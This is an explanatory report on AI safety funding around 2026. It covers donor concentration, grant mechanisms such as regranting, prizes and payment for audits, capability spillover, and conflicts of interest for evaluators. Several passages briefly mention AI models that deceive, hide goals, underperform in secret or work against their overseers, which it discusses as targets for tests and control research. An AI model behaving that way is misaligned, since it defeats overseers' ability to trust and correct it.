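New organisations could use large sums without overloading existing ones. Coefficient Giving's call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The $160 million for Resolution suggests that one new research organisation can use as much money as dozens of ordinary grants. Geneva Global, by contrast, argues that charity in general has too many pilot projects and needs money to expand proven ones. In AI safety, few methods have been around long enough to count as proven, so funders have less to expand. But a failed start-up takes up the time of experienced people who might have strengthened an existing group.

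The strongest argument for an early increase is Coefficient's own reason for hurrying, which is that organisations need time to prepare for larger sums. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their phones, found that many people it wanted to reach had no phone, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for phones before the new donors appeared. An AI safety group could similarly use a modest grant now to fill the senior posts it needs before it can expand.

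Coefficient is doing this on a much larger scale in global health. Reid (2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the extra money is partly meant to create programmes that later donors can expand. Of the $3.5 billion, $2 billion is for malaria. Malaria charities have years of measurements they can use to decide which programmes deserve expansion, and most AI safety groups don't.

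Work on present harms may have more unused capacity. Every large American city already has legal aid offices, consumer groups and civil rights organisations. Critics of Ransohoff's essay pointed out that the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, most of them very small. Grants of $250,000 each to 200 groups that help people challenge automated decisions would cost $50 million, half of what Humanity AI plans to spend in a year. Many of these groups would need technical help to examine hiring software, but they already know how to find clients and bring cases.

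### Lower standards and competition for staff

A sudden increase in money can lead funders to approve projects they would once have refused. This isn't a mistake if the money does more good there than it would anywhere else. The comparison matters most for donors who could easily give to other causes. If another $10 million for AI safety would produce only a few unnecessary papers, an Anthropic employee who cares about both AI safety and malaria prevention should give it to malaria prevention instead.

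Some bad projects do harm as well as waste money. An evaluation group with careless methods could certify a dangerous model as safe, and a company could then use the certificate to resist stricter rules. Funders can reduce this risk by starting with small grants and asking an outside expert to repeat a sample of each group's tests. But these checks take up the time of experienced people, who are already scarce in the field.

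Higher pay for work on catastrophic risk could also draw people away from present harms. For example, a bias-audit group with three engineers earning $120,000 each may lose a third of its technical staff if a new safety organisation offers one of them $300,000. Specialised researchers can't easily switch between the two agendas, but lawyers, policy specialists and operations staff can. Nobody seems to have tracked where they go.

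A donor who wants to prevent these losses can pay for raises on both sides. Raising the salaries of 50 people at audit groups by $100,000 each would cost $5 million a year, less than 0.1% of the money available for catastrophic risk in 2028 under the model. That would be a low price for keeping auditors if such moves turned out to be common. But the money belongs to different donors, and those who fund the new safety organisation may have no interest in replacing the auditor it hired.

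### Capability spillover

Safety research can make AI systems more powerful as well as safer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a method for training AI systems on people's preferences between behaviours. They hoped it would help AI pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. The method later helped turn language models into assistants like ChatGPT, which attracted vast investment in more powerful AI.

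A funder worried about spillover has to subtract the risk added by faster AI progress from the safety benefit. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by five in a million through better oversight, but also brings dangerous AI forward by one week. If losing a week of preparation adds one in a million to the risk, the programme still lowers the risk by four in a million overall. If losing a week adds ten in a million, the programme raises the risk by five in a million.

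The programme is responsible only for progress that would not have happened without it. If a company would have discovered the same training method three months later, the safety researchers' paper saves it at most three months. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so they would probably have found something similar to the 2017 method soon. They have much less reason to build a test that exposes their own models' deception.

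Even a small field can do harm. The 2017 method cost very little compared with the products it improved, so a project's cost doesn't reliably indicate its spillover. Funders can look instead at what the work would let a company do. A way to make agents follow long instructions reliably helps a developer a great deal in building a stronger model, while a database of incidents or a test for secret underperformance helps little.

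Training can also spill over into capability research. The field's research fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while the number of people working in AI safety is growing by perhaps 400 a year. Some fellows are students who will return to their degrees, but many will need jobs outside the field. If one in ten went into capability research, AI companies would gain 200 to 250 trained people a year, at least half as many as the safety field gains. Funding more fellowships without funding more safety jobs could increase that number.

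A larger budget also encourages people to relabel other work as safety. A team that makes chatbots more accurate can call its work "reliability", and scores on some safety tests rise whenever models become more capable, even without any safety work. A university department could rename an existing laboratory and apply for new money with the same staff and plans. Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capability research would screen out the worst cases but also some useful safety work. A funder might instead require applicants to name a specific danger and explain what result would show that they had failed to reduce it.

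### Ways to spend billions

The most direct way to spend more is to make larger grants. Coefficient's published AI grants for 2026 average $3.3 million. Funders would need about 2,100 grants of that size to spend $6.84 billion in a year, but only 137 grants of $50 million. A large grant also lets an organisation offer permanent jobs and reserve computing power in advance. But a mistake costs more, and an organisation that doubles its staff every year may end up with managers who have no management experience. Funders can tie later payments to agreed stages, which protects their money but gives the organisation less security.

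Donors can also hand the decisions to organisations that already employ grantmakers. Reich finds that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, finish giving during their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an existing funder could let them do all three. However, Berger expects organisations like Coefficient Giving to influence well under half of the new donors' money, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are already short of time.

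In regranting, a funder gives many people who know the field their own budgets, and they choose the recipients. If 100 regranters had $2 million each, they could give away $200 million without joining the funder's staff. They could also decide in days and find promising people whom a central office would miss.

The weakness of regranting is that an applicant needs to persuade only one regranter. Suppose 20 regranters consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 64%. Sharing rejections would reduce this risk, but one person's bad judgement could then block a good project. Regranters also tend to know the people they fund, so the funder needs rules about grants to friends and business partners.

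A prize lets a funder pay for results without choosing the right team in advance. In 1996 the XPRIZE Foundation offered a $10 million prize, later called the Ansari XPRIZE, for a privately built craft that could carry people to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams competed and together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004. An AI safety funder could hide a harmful goal in each of several models and pay any team that found them all. A funder concerned with present harms could do the same with bias hidden in hiring systems.

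Prizes work only if judges can recognise success. "Make superintelligence safe" would be a useless target because nobody could check the answer before it mattered. Judges could check whether a method finds goals the funder planted in a model, but the same method might miss goals that arise naturally. A prize also pays nothing until the end, so small groups may be unable to compete with companies unless the funder adds grants for early work. A competition may also end without a winner, as Google's $30 million contest to land a privately funded spacecraft on the Moon did in 2018.

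With payment for results, a funder promises to buy something that meets a published standard, from any number of suppliers. In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. An AI funder could offer $200,000 for each of the first 500 independent audits of hiring systems or frontier models that met its standard. That would commit $100 million and create steady work for new auditing firms. If only 50 audits qualified, the funder would spend $10 million and keep the rest.

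Suppliers would then have a reason to do the cheapest audit that met the standard, so the funder would need to write the standard carefully, recheck some audits and revise its terms as models changed. Audits of hiring systems would be easier to start with, because an inspector can repeat the test with new pairs of applications, while an inspector checking a deception audit might know only that the auditors had found nothing.

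## How dependence on a few donors steers research

Coefficient Giving expects to provide $1 billion of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table for 2026, or 54%. If the other funders give only the amounts in the cautious count, its share rises to about 71%. The share could also be lower, because Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which may include biosecurity. If $200 million of it went to biosecurity, Coefficient's share of the AI money would be 48%.

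Funding was even more concentrated in 2025, when Coefficient provided 72% of the listed money. Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the results. The listed funding scores 0.54 for 2025, slightly above the 0.5 that two equal funders would score, and 0.33 for 2026, about the same as three equal funders.

Todd wrote in January 2025 that many AI safety groups got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. If Good Ventures halved its grant to such a group, the group would lose 40% of its income. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether software could have experiences, and groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Those decisions may have been right, but a single funder's mistakes can leave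 a whole subject without money. The institute found another donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $1.6 million for it in 2025.

Coefficient has asked for more independent donors. It estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to these donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, because they include good work that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. Coefficient was trying to attract those donors, so it had a reason to favour a high estimate.

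### How donors shape an agenda

In a call for proposals, a funder tells researchers which questions it will pay to answer. Schmidt Sciences issued three in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of AI systems that interact with each other. A computer scientist who could work on any of these topics or on bias in hiring software would have found it easier to apply for funding for one of the three.

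Donors have more influence when they help to start organisations. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers later produced the widely quoted figure that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Manifund reports that Coefficient's call for founders automatically filters out ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to audit hiring systems would therefore be rejected before anyone read it.

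Renewals can affect what grantees say as well as what they study. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a researcher after learning of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A funder may reasonably refuse to support someone whose conduct it objects to, but other grantees could conclude that public statements can cost them funding, and so avoid controversy that the fund would have tolerated.

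Researchers often have to guess what a funder wants. In Manifund's table, the funders that accept general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient also takes applications for some of its programmes, but it finds most grants through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety funding, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. When a researcher drops an idea because it seems unlikely to attract money, there is no rejected application, so nobody can count how often this happens.

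Having more funders doesn't guarantee independent judgements. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also advises Schmidt Sciences, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The panel that gives opinions on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's disputed grants includes FAR.AI, which lists the fund among its main supporters. These people may be the best qualified, but an applicant they misjudge could lose several chances at funding at once.

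### Whether money or research attention moves first

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 helps show whether funders lead researchers or follow them. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, influential papers and the founding of organisations, each with a source. The author assigned the events to 129 actors and 18 directions, such as governance and interpretability, and compared the grants with yearly counts of preprints that matched search terms for each direction.

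Funding grew before publications in some fields but not in others. Grants for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, began in 2021, before the number of papers rose. Governance funding also grew before publications did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Interpretability papers increased from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants for the field. At the average number of papers per dollar, that amount would have produced about one thirty-seventh as many papers.

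The interpretability figure depends heavily on which money the author counted. Another $37 million would close the gap. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors, but the author kept investments separate from grants because investors expect a return. The genealogy also omits the budgets of AI companies' own interpretability teams, and puts $83.6 million of grants in mixed or non-safety categories.

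One of the genealogy's main conclusions, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, looks wrong. The genealogy lists about $335 million in grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient committed more than that in 2025 alone. Some of the government entries are also announced budgets for several years, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years.

The genealogy is more reliable for checking when an event happened than for ranking directions or explaining their growth. One person appears to have done all the coding, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. The author searched recent years more thoroughly, and warns that the event counts partly reflect this and that the explanations are interpretation. The number of papers found also depends on the search terms, and fell severalfold when the bare word "interpretability" was removed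 from one search.

Even with better dates for grants and papers, we couldn't tell how much donors steer research. Suppose grants for deception testing increase in 2027 and papers on the subject increase in 2028. The grants may have persuaded researchers to change subject, or funders may have noticed that researchers were already planning the work. Asking applicants what they would have studied without the grant would help separate these explanations, but applicants have a reason to give the answer a funder wants.

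### When a company's shares pay its evaluators

As donors give away fortunes made in AI, the people who test and criticise AI companies may come to depend on the value of those companies' shares for their funding. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and plans to fund independent evaluators of AI models. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, so Coefficient may soon pass Anthropic money to groups that evaluate Anthropic's models.

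If an evaluator's report hurts a company its donor has invested in, the donor may decide not to renew the evaluator's grant. This is a greater danger to the evaluator than the donor's loss on the shares, which often has little effect on the donor's ability to pay. Suppose an evaluator receives $10 million a year from a donor with $1 billion of a company's shares, then publishes a report that lowers the share price by 5%. The donor loses $50 million but can still easily pay the grant. An evaluator who expects the donor not to renew it might soften a conclusion or choose a safer subject without anyone asking.

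Donors can also change the field without influencing any individual grantee. Donors who work at an AI company and think it is developing AI responsibly will tend to fund groups that help it do so, and fewer will fund campaigns to stop it. After several years, the groups helping the company could have far more staff than the campaigns, even if everyone involved is honest.

In early 2026, a critic of this arrangement made two predictions that could test the criticism over five years: that Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest of the field. If other funding stayed at this year's level, the first would require about $1.2 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the current value of Anthropic's fund and its founders' and employees' pledges. The second is harder to interpret,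 since such groups might also grow slowly because they achieve less or because foundations can't easily pay for lobbying.

One reply is that donors always support what they believe in, and Anthropic's employees don't all believe the same things. Some may give to the company's critics. This is a good answer for much of AI safety, because an interpretability method can work no matter who paid for it. It is weaker for evaluators, because their results are valuable only if the evaluators would publish bad news. If a group never reports any, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is compromised or the models it tests are safe.

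Refusing the money also has drawbacks, because an evaluator with three staff and no conflicts of interest may miss dangers that a group of 30 would find. Coefficient's chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" companies "regulating themselves", and saw a role for philanthropy because governments move more slowly. But The Next Web points out that the money from founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all comes from the same few companies.

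### Safeguards and their limits

Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 it announced that it would by default give the resulting shares to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work independent. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would then profit if a policy raised the value of a company it had invested in. Manifund reports that Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027.

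The words "by default" allow exceptions, and Coefficient could still benefit indirectly. It already gives the malaria charity large sums, including $212 million that Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August. If the charity sold $50 million of donated shares and Coefficient cut its next grant by the same amount, Coefficient would have $50 million more for other work. Coefficient may not cut the grant, since the charity says it could use another $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. The rule also doesn't apply to AI shares that Coefficient's donors already own.

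Coefficient Giving also expects individual staff to refuse gifts from grantees where refusing is socially acceptable, disclose any gift worth more than $50, and get approval before accepting outside pay. These rules help against bribery, but friendship or the hope of a job at an AI company may influence a grantmaker more.

Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also accepts none from governments or from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. But a donor who works elsewhere could own AI shares. Even if Astralis reached its $100 million target, it would provide only about 5% of the money in Manifund's table, so most evaluators would still need other funders.

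A recipient can protect itself by limiting how much it takes from one source. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that developed alongside Coefficient, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. Most AI safety groups would struggle to do this. A group that gets $1.6 million of its $2 million budget from Coefficient would have to raise another $6 million elsewhere to bring that share to 20% or, failing that, accept only $100,000 from Coefficient and shrink its budget to $500,000. GiveWell's cap also excludes money Coefficient gives to the charities GiveWell recommends.

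Government grants reduce dependence on private donors but may still include company money. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million in the UK's Alignment Project, and Manifund lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. If a public body chooses the projects without consulting the companies, they can't directly reward favourable results, but they can still decline to fund the next round. Governments also have their own priorities. Britain, for example, excluded bias from its AI institute's work.

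### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was 69% of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy recorded for technical AI safety that year. The grant's main stated purpose was a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help shape its approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI.

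OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The Amodeis left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, the same year Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and Toner then left the board.

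Many people worried about catastrophic risk now regard Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as a mistake, because it gave money and credibility to a company that went on to speed up AI development. The grant supplied almost a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says its nonprofit received in donations. But Microsoft's first investment was over 30 times as large, and OpenAI might well have raised it without Open Philanthropy's help. Nobody can measure how much the support of a respected safety funder helped OpenAI recruit staff.

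Judged by its stated purpose, the grant did get Open Philanthropy a voice on the board, but board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell which decisions Karnofsky changed. The money could not have given him influence for long. In 2017 OpenAI might have changed its plans to keep $10 million a year, but once it could raise billions, losing that amount would hardly have mattered. Funders who want lasting influence over a fast-growing company need rights that don't depend on the company needing their money. Even those rights may not be enough. The directors who dismissed Altman had the legal authority to do so, but OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computing power.

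### Who pays for research on present harms

Work on present harms also depends on a small group of foundations. Humanity AI plans to give $100 million a year, which is all of this funding on the narrow count and 44% of the $226 million on the wider count. Its ten partners have separate budgets, so one mistake should be less likely to affect all the grants than it would be with a single funder. But the partners also choose some grants together through a pooled fund, and a research group may depend on several partners at once. The AI Now Institute, for example, was awarded $500,000 from the pooled fund and $2 million from MacArthur.

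Humanity AI's partners shape research in the same ways Coefficient does. Their open call excluded research-only proposals, which gave university teams a reason to add a community project. This may produce more useful work than another academic paper on bias. Many grantees may have to seek renewals at the same time when the five-year initiative ends.

Tenured professors have some protection, since they are hard to dismiss for criticising a company. Their students and junior researchers still need grants, though, and a study of a chatbot or a hiring system may require data that only the company has. Technology companies also fund some of this research. In 2019 Amazon agreed to pay half the cost of a $20 million US National Science Foundation programme on fairness in AI. The foundation chose the projects, much as the British government does with the Alignment Project.

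Researchers inside companies are more exposed. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said the company had fired her. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, with support from the Ford Foundation and others. She no longer depended on an employer whose products she studied, but the institute needed foundations to renew their grants.

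The most serious conflict of interest may come from the OpenAI Foundation's planned research on how AI affects young people. Several states are suing OpenAI over harm to children, and a study that found such harm could strengthen the states' cases and lower the value of the foundation's stake in the company. The foundation could limit the problem by letting an outside panel choose the researchers and by guaranteeing their right to publish. Critics of catastrophic-risk funding should demand the same protection for this research as they would for tests of deception by AI models.

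### How to check a funder's choices

To tell whether a funder follows evidence, an outsider needs to know why it chose a project, what it turned down and what the project achieved. Many AI safety funders publish little of this, as Manifund's notes show.

| Funder | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A database of grants with short descriptions | Some of its largest grants of 2026 |
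| OpenAI Foundation | Totals for all its programmes | A list of AI resilience grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recipients and amounts, by track | The names of two of its 12 evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Grants made through Manifund's website | Its own list of grants or yearly totals |
| Transformative AI Fund | No grants so far | Its first report, promised by the end of 2026 |
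| grantmaking.ai | Numbers of applications funded, endorsed and screened out, and a retrospective | Long-term results, since its round closed only in July |

A list of grants doesn't explain why a funder made them. In one entry, Open Philanthropy records $30,000 over three years for a research group and describes the group's work as studying how humans and AI systems interact. The entry doesn't include what the funder expected the grant to achieve or why it seemed better than other projects. A more useful entry would include a prediction, such as "we think there is a 60% chance that an AI company will use this test within two years". After two years, anyone could check how accurate such predictions had been.

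Rejections are harder to publish because they can embarrass applicants and hurt their chances with other donors. A funder could instead publish the number of rejections in each subject and the most common reasons for them. Manifund avoids the problem by making every proposal on its website public from the start, so outsiders can see which ones nobody funded. But this may deter people with sensitive projects.

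Somebody other than the recipient also needs to judge the work in follow-up reports, because a group seeking renewal has a reason to describe its results generously. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report covered grants up to March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed. Humanity AI made its first pooled awards in May 2026, so it still has time to plan independent reviews before most of the results come in.

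Grantmaking.ai's 2026 round would be a good test of whether grants make a difference. In 2028, outside experts could compare what the 33 funded applicants had achieved with what the 58 endorsed but unfunded ones had, without knowing who had received a grant. The funded projects were probably stronger to begin with, so the fairest comparison would be between those that only just received money and those that only just missed out. If the funded group achieved much more, that would be good evidence that the money had helped, but if the two groups achieved about the same, the grants probably made little difference.
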